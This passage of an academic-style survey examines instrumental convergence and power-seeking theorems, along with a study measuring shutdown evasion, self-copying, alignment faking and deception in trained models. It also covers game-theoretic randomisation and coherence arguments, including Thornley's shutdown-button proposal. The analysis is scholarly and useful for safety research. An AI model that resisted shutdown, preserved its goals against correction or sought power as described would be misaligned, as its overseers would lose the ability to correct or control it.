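where P_A(w) is the probability of world w if Sia does A. The square root is 1 for an act with a certain result, 0.71 for an act with two equally likely results, and 0.32 for an act with ten. An act with many possible results averages many random desires, so its expected utility is usually close to the middle. An act with one certain result is more likely to be either the best or the worst of the options, and Sia takes the best.

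This bias can be modest. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia chooses the one that leaves least to chance about 38% of the time and the others about 33% and 29%, so even the most likely act is chosen less than half the time. He also proves that Sia will choose any given one of n acts with a probability of at least 1/2^(n − 1), which is 25% for three acts.

An agent that prefers to leave less to chance need not prefer backups, because a plan can make the future predictable without being redundant. Smashing the cauldron, for example, guarantees that it will be empty, so whether it is full is not left to chance. Backups can even leave slightly more to chance, as measured by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities, where a lower value means that more is left to chance. A plan with one route has probabilities of 0.9 for success and 0.1 for failure, which gives 0.9055.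 Suppose the agent instead tries up to three routes in turn, and Sia's worlds differ according to which one works. The probabilities are then 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001, which gives 0.9045. The backups raise the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.999, but they make it slightly harder to predict exactly how events will unfold.

Backups are useful to an agent that values success about equally whichever route led to it. An agent whose desires are chosen independently at random will almost never have this pattern of desires. For example, Sia might love a world in which a van delivers the document and hate one in which a cyclist does. Gallow's method is a fair way to represent complete ignorance about an agent's goals, but a poor model of an agent with a recognisable task.

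Sia also tends to choose acts that lead to more choices later. Suppose five prizes appear, one a day, and the game ends when Sia takes one. Four of the five possible plans begin by waiting, so Sia waits on the first day with 80% probability. For similar reasons, it often prefers to keep its present desires. Suppose changing them would commit it to one outcome, while keeping them would let it choose between two. If the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times out of three. Gallow regards preserving one's desires as the best supported of Bostrom's convergent goals. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or greater intelligence.

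The preference for later choices can conflict with the preference for leaving less to chance. Gallow's example is a repeated game of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger, with a one-in-six chance of dying, and face the same choice again if it survives. The safe option leaves least to chance. But if the game allows up to five pulls, five of the six possible plans begin with pulling the trigger, so an agent that picked a plan at random would usually pull it at least once. Sia's chance of surviving all five pulls is only about 40%. An agent that favours later choices therefore does not always protect its ability to make them.

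### Keeping options open

Alexander Turner and colleagues had obtained related results in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates their theorems before criticising them. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less by a factor γ per step. The power of a state s is the average, over the reward functions the agent might have, of how well it could do from there:

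Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the total discounted reward from following the best policy from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the reward the agent can still influence, and the fraction at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues prove that if one state offers a matching copy of every future that another offers, it has at least as much power as the other for most reward functions. Under some further conditions, moving towards the larger set of futures also tends to be the best policy. "Most" here means that, of all the possible ways to rearrange the rewards among the states, at least as many favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

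In one example, the agent can enter either of two rooms or shut down. The right-hand room has two places where it can remain, and the left-hand room has one. Shutdown is a single, permanent state, so it is the best choice only if its reward is high. Under most arrangements of the rewards, the agent therefore does better by entering a room than by shutting down, and better in the right-hand room than in the left.

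Keeping options open means keeping different outcomes available, which is different from adding backups that lead to the same outcome. The theorems also describe what an observer who doesn't know the agent's rewards should expect. An agent that knows its rewards and can predict its surroundings will go straight to the best state, even if that means shutting down. An agent has a reason to keep options open only if it might later learn something that would change its choice.

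Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, needs weaker assumptions than Gallow. His random goals favour no outcome in advance and exclude no pattern of preferences, but they need not be independent. He describes an agent's position by its set of "lotteries", which are the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about. An agent has more power if this set is larger, and Tarsney compares four meanings of "larger":

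| X gives more power than Y if... | An agent with random goals... |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y does, and others | is more likely to choose X |
| X extends Y's set in every direction | almost certainly chooses X |
| X offers every lottery that Y does, and others, once the outcomes are relabelled | is at least as likely to choose X as Y |
| X extends Y's set in every direction, once the outcomes are relabelled | is more likely to choose X |

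A free backup fits the top row. With one copy of its document, the courier agent can make the probability of delivery anything from 0 to 0.9. A second copy raises the upper limit to 0.99 and removes no options, since the agent can leave it at the depot. The backup does not extend the set in every direction, because it would not help an agent that wanted the delivery to fail. Money and computing power come closer to doing so, because they help with almost any goal. Tarsney accepts that real choices rarely fit these definitions exactly, since nearly every action rules something out.

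He also proves that no definition of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict what agents with random goals will choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. A second lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that is content with any outcome but one gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and about 0.92 from the second. An agent that wants just one outcome gets 0.11 from the first and 0.25 from the second. The kind of power an agent seeks therefore depends on whether it mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome or get the best one.

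The difficulty largely disappears if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. An agent with almost any goal would find this chance attractive, unless its other prospects were already very good or it had to give up a lot to seek power. Tarsney expects his results to be much less informative about AI agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful have rivals and seeking power carries great risks.

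Thorstad argues that neither the theorems nor the informal arguments show that AI agents would seek enough power to cause a catastrophe. An agent may not pursue something that would be useful to it, or may pursue it only within limits. He would find more money useful, but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An agent with only one goal would have no other values to restrain it, so the strength of his objection depends on how many goals AI systems turn out to have.

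His objection to counting options is harder to answer. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so one could make an AI safe by offering it Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

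Thorstad adds that training does not select among arrangements of rewards at random. Someone who helps an old lady across the street does not have kind values by luck, no matter how many crueller arrangements are possible. This undermines predictions based on counting possible goals, but it does not affect the calculation about backups, which depends only on the agent's actual goal and what the agent gives up to add each backup.

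### Tests on trained models

Experiments can test whether training makes models more inclined to pursue the usual instrumental goals. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) followed one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its later training. The model first learned to imitate good answers and then to favour the better of two answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

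The researchers gave 16 saved versions of the model the same 76 tasks from a benchmark covering six kinds of behaviour: evading shutdown, hacking, making copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. In one task, the model manages a small team and reports to a boss who may replace it if the project looks likely to fail. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each reply from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.5 or more as instrumental behaviour.

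| Stage of training | Share of replies with instrumental behaviour |
|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

Between the imitation stage and the final version, 13 tasks changed from instrumental to not instrumental, and three changed the other way. The paper gives slightly different significance figures in its abstract and main text, but both support a real decline. The rate of instrumental behaviour also fell in a larger model with 32 billion parameters, from 35.5% to 22.4%, though the researchers tested it only at the beginning and end of this training. At both points, its rate was higher than the smaller model's.

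The decline is better established than the early peak. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of the final version's replies but on only 55% at step 200, which is little better than chance. The researchers found no sign that harmful wording in the tasks explained the overall pattern. But their limit of 1,024 tokens per reply may have contributed to it. Reasoning models often write longer replies as this kind of training continues, and the limit could cut a reply off before the plan appears.

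Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for correct mathematics or code gives it little direct reason to gather resources or protect itself. But they measured what the model wrote about imagined situations, and a model may write less about such plans without being less likely to carry them out. Their overall figures also combine six kinds of behaviour, of which only self-copying resembles a backup. A direct test of the backup argument would vary the resources each route requires and its reliability, and check whether an agent's number of backups changed as the calculation predicts.

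## When do opponents and unknown conditions reward variety?

The calculations about backups assumed that the agent's actions don't affect each route's chance of failure. Under that assumption, an agent may want several routes, but it gains nothing by choosing between them at random. Random choice becomes useful when an opponent can predict the agent, because the opponent can exploit any habit. Variety can also be useful when the agent doesn't know how good its options are, since an agent that always acts the same way may never discover a better one.

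### Why chance does not help in a fixed world

A mixed strategy is a policy that chooses between actions by chance, as when a driver tosses a coin between two roads. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, sets out the standard argument against it. If an agent takes each action a with probability δ(a), its expected utility is

EU(δ) = Σ δ(a) · EU(a)

The expected utility of choosing at random is an average of the options' expected utilities, so, as with a mixture of investments, it cannot exceed the highest of them. If the bridge has an expected utility of 0.5 and the tunnel 0.4, tossing a fair coin gives 0.45. Zollman (2020) explains in *On the normative status of mixed strategies* that, under standard theory, an agent may toss a coin only when it finds the options equally good, and it never has to.

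The argument assumes that the agent can carry out any plan, which it may not be able to do if its memory is limited. In one of Icard's examples, a driver passes 35 stop signs. Running a sign carries a 10% chance of a ticket that costs 20, and stopping K times causes wear that costs 1.1^K in total. The best plan is to stop 32 times and run three signs, at an expected cost of 27.1. A driver who cannot remember what happened at earlier signs cannot follow this plan. Always stopping costs 28.1, but running each sign with a probability of 0.1 costs 27.4 on average. Randomness makes up for the missing memory, so a driver with a better memory would need less randomness.

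An agent may also be unable to assign a single probability to an outcome. Zollman imagines a traveller who knows only that the chance of a delay to her first flight is between 20% and 70%. A trip with a short layover is worth 1 to her if that flight is on time and 0 if it is late. Suppose a longer trip is worth 0.2 if the flight is on time, because she will regret the wasted hours, and 0.5 if it is late. One cautious rule is to judge each option by its expected utility under the least favourable probability. By this rule, the short trip scores 0.30, the long trip 0.26, and choosing between them with a fair coin about 0.36. The coin flip scores highest because the short trip does worst when a delay is most likely and the long trip does worst when a delay is least likely.

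Zollman objects that this preference doesn't last once the coin is tossed. If the result is the short trip, the traveller is back to 0.30 and would rather toss again.

### Opponents who can predict the agent

In rock-paper-scissors, let a win count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. If an agent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, its average score is:

| Opponent plays | Agent's average score |
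|---|---|
| Rock | p − s |
| Paper | s − r |
| Scissors | r − p |

The three scores add up to zero, so at least one is negative unless all three are zero, which requires r = p = s = 1/3. An opponent who knows the agent's probabilities can choose the row that is worst for the agent. If the agent plays rock 40% of the time and the others 30% each, the opponent can always play paper and gain 0.1 points per game on average. If the agent always plays rock, the opponent can win every game by playing paper.

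Playing all three equally often follows the minimax idea, which is to choose the policy whose worst case is least bad. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any two-player game with a finite number of strategies, where one player's gain is the other's loss,

max_x min_y V(x, y) = min_y max_x V(x, y)

Here x and y are the two players' mixed strategies, and V is the first player's average score. The highest average the first player can guarantee is therefore also the lowest average the second player can hold the first to. In rock-paper-scissors, this value is 0. Without mixing, the two sides of the equation differ, because a player who has to reveal a definite choice always loses.

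The best mixture can be uneven. Suppose a robber waits for the courier agent on one of two roads. A delivery over the bridge is worth 1, a slower delivery through the tunnel is worth 0.8, and a robbery is worth 0. If the robber knows the agent's policy, the agent should take the bridge with probability 4/9, which guarantees an average of 0.44 wherever the robber waits. It uses the better road less than half the time because a sensible robber would wait there more often. If the robber instead chose a road each day by tossing a fair coin, regardless of the agent's policy, the agent should always take the bridge, for an average of 0.5.

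The courier agent itself has a reason to diversify here, even though it has only one goal. How strong that reason is depends on who can predict whom. Icard points out that if an opponent seems even slightly more likely to play rock than paper or scissors, always playing paper is better than any mixture. A more capable agent may therefore have less need to randomise against opponents it can predict, but it still needs to against opponents as capable as itself.

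### Variety at different levels of skill

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, studied how the number of competing styles in a game changes with skill. In what they call a "game of skill", practice makes players better overall, but players of similar strength have styles that beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. Their formal definition sorts strategies into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within layers. The layers get larger from the top to the middle, then smaller towards the bottom. With height as skill and width as layer size, the game is shaped like a spinning top. The bottom is narrow because few strategies lose to all the others.

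Real games don't fit this structure exactly, so the researchers grouped strategies more loosely. They found a mixture of strategies that no strategy in the game could beat on average, and put the strategies in that mixture into a first cluster. They then removed these and repeated the process with the rest. The size of each cluster measures the variety of play at that level.

Tic-tac-toe has about 10^567 strategies, so the researchers worked with samples. For each of eight small games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on tiny boards, they made 2,000 players from standard search programs. Most of the programs looked up to nine moves ahead, and some of these were designed to lose. Each program had 50 versions that made different random choices. Removing duplicates left about 1,000 players per game. For the ninth game, the video game StarCraft II, the researchers used 900 agents from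 the training of AlphaStar, a program by the AI company DeepMind.

In all nine games, the clusters were largest at intermediate skill and shrank as skill increased further. Some variety remained even among the strongest players of Go on a 3 × 3 board.

The sampling method may explain part of this shape. Some programs moved at random when they could not search to the end of the game, which let weak programs differ more than strong ones. Crowding at middling strength may also contribute. Czarnecki and colleagues found the same shape in artificial games where each strategy has a random strength, drawn from a bell curve, and each match-up adds random noise. Most strategies in such a game have middling strength, and cycles are most common where there are the most strategies to form them.

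The pattern also fails in Blotto, a game in which each player divides soldiers among several battlefields and tries to win as many battlefields as possible. Clusters in Blotto keep growing with skill. Any fixed division of the soldiers loses to some other division, so a strong player has to place its soldiers unpredictably.

*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) looked for the spinning-top pattern in human play, using records of more than a billion online games. It treated each band of player ratings as one strategy and counted how often three bands beat one another in a cycle. Cycles were most common at ratings between 1300 and 1700 in every year studied, and the clusters were largest there too.

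The large number of games makes this evidence look stronger than it is. Each band averages the play of many people, so a cycle between bands reveals little about individual styles. When two bands had never met, the researchers filled the gap with the result their ratings predicted, and such predictions never form cycles by themselves. These gaps are probably most common at very high and very low ratings, where there are few players, so filling them may have exaggerated the narrowing at both ends.

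The spinning top, if it is real, suggests that strong players resemble one another more than middling players do, but a single strong player could still use many methods. It also describes contests with fixed rules in which one player's gain is the other's loss, unlike most work that people give to AI agents. Defending a computer network is closer to such a contest, but it resembles Blotto more than chess because the defender has to spread limited effort over many possible targets. A more capable defender might therefore need more variety.

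### Exploration

An agent without an opponent may still vary its actions to learn which is best. The standard model is the multi-armed bandit, named after a slot machine with several levers whose odds the player does not know. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, give an example with three actions:

| Action | Tries | Successes | Probability that it is the best |
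|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 600 | 82% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 400 | About 0% |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 18% |

A greedy agent takes whichever action has the best record, so it will probably choose action 1 forever and never find out whether action 3 is better. If it instead picked an action at random now and then, it would try action 2 as often as action 3, although action 2 is almost certainly worse than action 1.

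Thompson sampling, introduced in 1933, concentrates these experiments where they are useful. For each action, the agent draws a plausible success rate at random from its beliefs, then takes the action with the highest draw. If it initially considers all success rates equally likely, its beliefs about an action with S successes and F failures follow a Beta(S + 1, F + 1) distribution, a curve that narrows as evidence accumulates. The agent chooses each action with the same probability it assigns to that action being the best, so it takes action 3 in 18% of rounds.

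This variety fades as the agent learns. If action 3 succeeds in ten of 25 tries, the probability that it is the best falls to about 2%, and the agent rarely tries it again. If action 3 does very well instead, the agent switches from action 1 to action 3.

The reward lost by exploring is also limited. An agent's regret is the total reward it loses by not choosing the best action every time. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) states that with K actions and T rounds, the expected regret of Thompson sampling is at most a constant times √(KT ln T). This limit grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round approaches zero. As T rises from a thousand to a million, the limit on this average falls by a factor of about 22.

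When an agent explores, the agent itself diversifies, even if its designers chose the rule it follows. Exploration requires variety, but the variety doesn't have to be random. Icard notes that an agent with definite beliefs and unlimited computing power could work out the best sequence of experiments in advance, without ever needing to choose at random. That calculation is far too large for most real problems, so practical agents use simpler rules. An agent in a changing world has a reason to keep exploring, because its old results become less reliable.

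Agents that have finished training can still meet unfamiliar conditions. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to name the item of clothing in a picture. It lost a point for each wrong guess and could keep guessing until it was right. On new pictures, it either guessed correctly at once or kept repeating the same wrong answer. Two other agents did equally well in training but better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other worked through the answers from most to least likely. The original agent had learned the right answers to the training pictures, so training had given it no reason to learn a second guess.

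An agent must remember its earlier guesses to work through the possible answers in turn, and without that memory, choosing at random can be very valuable. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that when agents see only part of their situation, the best random policy can outperform the best deterministic one by an arbitrarily large margin. This applies to agents that act only on what they currently see.

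### Rewarding an agent for variety

Designers can also reward an agent directly for varying its actions. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning does this by maximising

J = E[Σ (r_t + α H(π(·|s_t)))]

where r_t is the reward at step t. H is the entropy of the policy π in the state s_t, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the available actions. The number α sets the size of the bonus for entropy. For a single choice, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(r/α). If one route is worth 2 and another 1, an agent with α = 1 takes the better route 73% of the time, and an agent with α = 0.1 takes it 99.995% of the time.

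The agent gives up some reward by sometimes taking the worse route, but this can protect it if the rewards change. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) prove in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* that this kind of training is equivalent to a game against an adversary who chooses the rewards within certain limits. The adversary does most damage by targeting the actions that the agent takes most often. If the agent divides its choices 73% to 27%, the adversary's best response makes the two routes equally rewarding, so the agent would gain nothing by changing how often it takes each.

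*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) extends the result to changes in how the world responds to actions. This guarantee is weaker because it gives only a lower limit on performance, and to obtain it for a given reward, designers have to train the agent on a more pessimistic version of that reward. The range of changes it covers grows with the policy's entropy, so a small entropy bonus provides little protection.

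In one of the paper's experiments, a simulated robot learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers then put an obstacle in the way. After ordinary training, the robot always used one route and almost always hit the obstacle, but after maximum-entropy training it used many routes and often got past. In another task, the robot had to insert a peg into a hole. Both kinds of training worked nearly every time if the hole moved only slightly. If it moved by 1.5 or 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy robot succeeded, and if it moved further, neither did.

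Variety can be harmful where success requires precision. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) describes an agent that first chooses between a good state and a bad one. In the good state, a tenth of the possible actions earn 1 and the rest lose 20. In the bad state, every action loses 1. Actions are numbers between −1 and 1, so the entropy of choosing evenly from a range is the natural logarithm of its width. With an entropy weight of α = 1, the good state is worth about 1 + ln 0.2 = −0.6, and the bad one about −1 + ln 2 = −0.3. The agent therefore prefers the bad state, because the extra entropy from varying its actions freely there outweighs the lower reward.

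Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with a simulated drone. A leading maximum-entropy method learned to fly it under simplified physics but always failed under realistic physics, while a standard method succeeded.

In maximum-entropy training, the agent varies its actions because the designers have in effect given it a second goal, to be unpredictable for its own sake. An agent that uses Thompson sampling settles on a strategy once it has learned enough, but a maximum-entropy agent with a fixed bonus keeps varying its actions after it has nothing left to learn.

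### Storing many solutions

Quality-diversity search looks for many good solutions that differ from one another. One well-known method, MAP-Elites, sorts solutions into cells according to how they behave. It repeatedly makes a small random change to a stored solution, tests the result and keeps it if it is better than the solution already in its cell. A mediocre solution can therefore remain in the collection if no better one behaves in the same way.

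In 2015, Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune and colleagues used this method to prepare a six-legged robot for damage. They sorted its possible gaits by how much of the time each leg touched the ground. Five levels for each of the six legs gave 5^6 = 15,625 cells, and a search in simulation filled about 13,000 of them. The researchers then damaged the real robot, for example by removing a leg. The robot tried the gait with the best predicted speed and measured how well it worked. If the result was poor, it lowered its predictions for similar gaits and tried a different one. It typically found a gait that worked in less than two minutes, without diagnosing the damage.

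The designers built the variety into the search, and the robot used it for a single goal, walking quickly. The stored gaits served as backups, but nobody had to plan one for each kind of damage. The designers had sorted the gaits by how much they used each leg, which helped because a robot with a broken leg needs a gait that relies less on that leg.

Programs that learn by playing against themselves need to keep a variety of strategies for another reason. If a program learns rock-paper-scissors by always training to beat its latest version, it will cycle through rock, paper and scissors without getting any better. Training against a population of earlier strategies can prevent this. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that in a layered game of skill, a population as large as the widest layer is enough to prevent such cycling, as long as each new strategy beats every current member.

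They also tested a less demanding rule, under which each new strategy only had to beat the population on average. In every real game, small populations cycled through strategies. Above a critical population size, training reached the best strategies in almost all cases. Sanjaya and colleagues found that a population of 50 was enough in the chess data.

AlphaStar, which reached StarCraft II's highest human rank in 2019, trained in a league of this kind. Its main agents played against one another and against earlier versions. The league also included "exploiters", which trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. Because an exploiter did not need to be good against everyone, it could specialise in a single surprise attack, which the main agents then had to learn to survive.

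The designers created this variety by giving the agents different opponents to beat. Each agent could still settle on a narrow style, and Czarnecki and colleagues note that neural networks trained on games tend to become almost deterministic. A main agent that has trained against hundreds of styles may therefore be hard to exploit even if it uses few of them itself.

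## Does rationality require an agent to have one goal?

A trader can exploit an agent whose preferences are inconsistent. An influential argument in AI safety, the coherence argument, starts from this risk. It holds that capable agents will avoid needless losses, so their preferences will become consistent enough for an observer to describe them as maximising the expected value of a single utility function. People often conclude that such an agent would have a single goal.

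### Money pumps

Suppose the courier agent can keep one vehicle at a time. It prefers a scooter to a van, a bicycle to a scooter, and a van to a bicycle, and it will pay £1 for any swap it likes. It starts with a van, and a trader makes three offers:

1. The agent pays £1 to swap the van for a scooter.
2. It pays £1 to swap the scooter for a bicycle.
3. It pays £1 to swap the bicycle for the van.

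The agent now has its original van and £3 less. The trader can repeat the cycle until the agent runs out of money, so philosophers call this a money pump. The agent liked every swap, but its strategy was "dominated", meaning that another available strategy was better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The agent could have refused every offer and kept its money.

An agent that knew about all three offers beforehand might foresee the outcome and refuse the first. Philosophers have therefore designed more elaborate money pumps for such agents.

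### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a proof of the theorem behind the coherence argument in 1947. It concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries, and has four axioms:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any lotteries X and Y, the agent prefers X, prefers Y or is indifferent between them. |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. |
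| Independence | If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance of Y (and otherwise Z). |
| Continuity | If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse. |

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function U such that, for all lotteries X and Y,

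the agent prefers X to Y exactly when EU(X) > EU(Y)

The utilities come from the agent's own choices. We can give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. If the courier agent is indifferent between a late parcel and a lottery with a 40% chance of a punctual parcel and a 60% chance of a lost one, the late parcel has a utility of 0.4.

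The theorem is not about exploitation. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that AI safety researchers have confused it with money-pump arguments, which link violating the axioms to losses but depend on further assumptions about how agents behave. He also checks several other results that researchers have cited. One of them, the Complete Class Theorem, does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

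### One utility function with many values

The axioms restrict how an agent trades off the things it values, but not how many things it values. For example, Omohundro's robot that plays both chess and checkers can satisfy all four axioms.

The axioms forbid an agent from trading one good for another at a rate that changes from one choice to the next. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then switches to a better $7 membership that includes morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and cannot go to the morning classes. The assistant wants its user to have a gym, a better gym and more money, but gives these different weights in different comparisons. To become coherent, it would have to settle what morning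 classes are worth in dollars, but it could still want all three things.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) points out that it is harder to predict whether a maximiser will resist being shut down if it has several goals. Staying in operation might help with one goal and conflict with another, such as respect for what humans want, so whether it resists depends on how it weighs them.

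### Can any behaviour count as maximising?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that describing an agent as an expected utility maximiser says almost nothing about its behaviour. For any policy, we can define a utility function over histories and actions:

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Whatever the agent does, it maximises this function perfectly. A robot twitching on the floor also maximises it, although nobody would say it was pursuing a goal. Even the agent that paid £3 to get its own van back might have wanted exactly those swaps. Grace notes that a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not fallen for a money pump.

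Grace accepts that an observer can always invent a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour, but argues that the agent's actual preferences still matter. She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. The first couple is happy to sit and talk. In the second car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Only the second couple has a reason to settle the matter and drive off. Similarly, an agent that actually wants money has a reason to stop paying for swaps that return it to where it started. Its designers also have a reason to correct it, and it may lose out to competitors that waste less.

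Other defenders add that training usually scores systems on their results. A system that spent its resources repeatedly returning to where it started would score badly, so training should remove that habit and any preference for circular trades. This is a good reason to expect less of the waste that training can detect, but it depends on how people train AI systems and does not follow from the theorem alone.

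Grace also expects coherent agents to look more goal-directed, because they stop working against themselves. She does not claim to know how strong the pressure is, and notes that humans still break the axioms in well-known experiments. She expects an agent that becomes coherent to stay much the same, only less conflicted. If it is inconsistent about whether a red ball is worth ten or fifteen blue ones, it will probably settle on about 12 and still value both colours. It is unlikely to start wanting something else entirely. The pressure she describes therefore favours steady trade-offs between goals rather than fewer goals.

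### Incomplete preferences

Thornley mainly disputes the completeness axiom, which rules out what he calls preferential gaps. An agent with a preferential gap between two options has no preference between them but is not indifferent either. Adding a small bonus to one option can distinguish a gap from indifference. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot gains an extra dollar. But someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference when the egg comes with a dollar.

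An agent with several final goals and no fixed rate of exchange between them would have gaps of this kind. If such an agent were bound to lose money, it would have a reason to combine its goals into one utility function. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump that seems to show that it is. The agent starts with the egg and the dollar, and can keep them or swap them for the album. If it takes the album, it can then swap that for the egg alone. It has no preference against either swap, so it might make both and end up a dollar worse off.

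The agent might make these swaps, but its preferences don't require it to. Thornley proposes that it never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it would keep the album. He shows that this policy protects the agent from every pump of this kind and never makes it act against its preferences. The policy could cause a problem only if every remaining option was worse than something the agent had turned down, and an agent that looked ahead would have avoided that position. The proof assumes that the agent knows what offers are coming and that its strict preferences are transitive.

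The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends the money-pump argument. He argues that once the agent holds the album, the dollar it could have kept is no longer available, so it has no reason to refuse the egg. He holds that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen, a principle called decision-tree separability. Even if this principle is a sound rule of rationality, it is weak evidence about what AI systems will do. Designers could train an agent to take past offers into account, and an agent that foresaw the pump would have a good reason to adopt Thornley's policy in advance.

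If Thornley is right, his objection weakens the coherence argument for more than one axiom. Gustafsson's 2022 book gives money pumps for all four axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), but the money pumps for the last three assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

Thornley also hopes that an agent with a suitable gap would neither try to press its own shutdown button nor try to stop anyone else from pressing it. As Thorstad explains, Thornley proved that, under certain conditions, an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects when the button stays unpressed, and will try to press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after shutdown.

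### Subagents and contracts

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth suggested that a system with incomplete preferences might be best understood as a committee. Each member, or subagent, maximises its own utility function, and the committee acts only if every member agrees. He gave the example of financial markets, where a trade happens only when both sides want it.

Wentworth later changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which he wrote with David Lorell, explains why with an example about pizza. John and David share one pizza and receive random offers to exchange it for another. Either of them can veto an exchange. The first two columns of figures are their utilities, and the third adds them together:

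| Topping | David | John | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Suppose John and David have a mushroom pizza. John would veto exchanging it for anchovy, and if they had anchovy, David would veto exchanging it for pepperoni. Yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they could do better by signing a contract in which John gives up his veto on the first exchange and David gives up his on the second.

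The contract can be unfair if one kind of offer is more common than the other, so Wentworth and Lorell have the two men give up their vetoes at random, with probabilities chosen to keep the chance of ending with anchovy the same. If 10 percentage points of probability move from mushroom to anchovy and another 10 from anchovy to pepperoni, each man's expected utility rises by 0.1. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that systems with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them, after which they act like a single utility maximiser.

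*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* distinguishes two standards that help explain the dispute. The weaker standard is avoiding money pumps, and the stricter one is taking every certain gain. The pizza committee never accepts a loss, so it meets the weaker standard, but it fails the stricter one because it passes up pepperoni. The character who speaks for Wentworth's earlier view argues that real groups rarely meet the stricter standard.

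In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley answered that the committee's problem is short-sightedness. An agent that foresees that anchovy can lead to pepperoni will accept the anchovy, even though it has no preference between anchovy and mushroom, so it needs no contract. Wentworth objected that real agents seldom know which offers are coming. Thornley replied that they can treat an uncertain future as a lottery. If there is a 50% chance of a pepperoni offer, and the agent would accept it with probability p, then taking the anchovy gives a 0.5p chance of pepperoni and otherwise anchovy. The agent can compare this lottery with mushroom and still avoid a dominated strategy.

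A different weakness, which is harder for Thornley to repair, is that an agent has no similar reason to protect a gap in its preferences. An agent usually has a reason to protect a preference, because losing it would lead to choices the agent now considers bad. But if someone turned a gap between two options into a preference for one, the agent would choose that option, which it does not now consider worse than the other. Thornley calls this a serious limitation for his shutdown proposal. Gaps may therefore disappear over time even if they are safe from exploitation.

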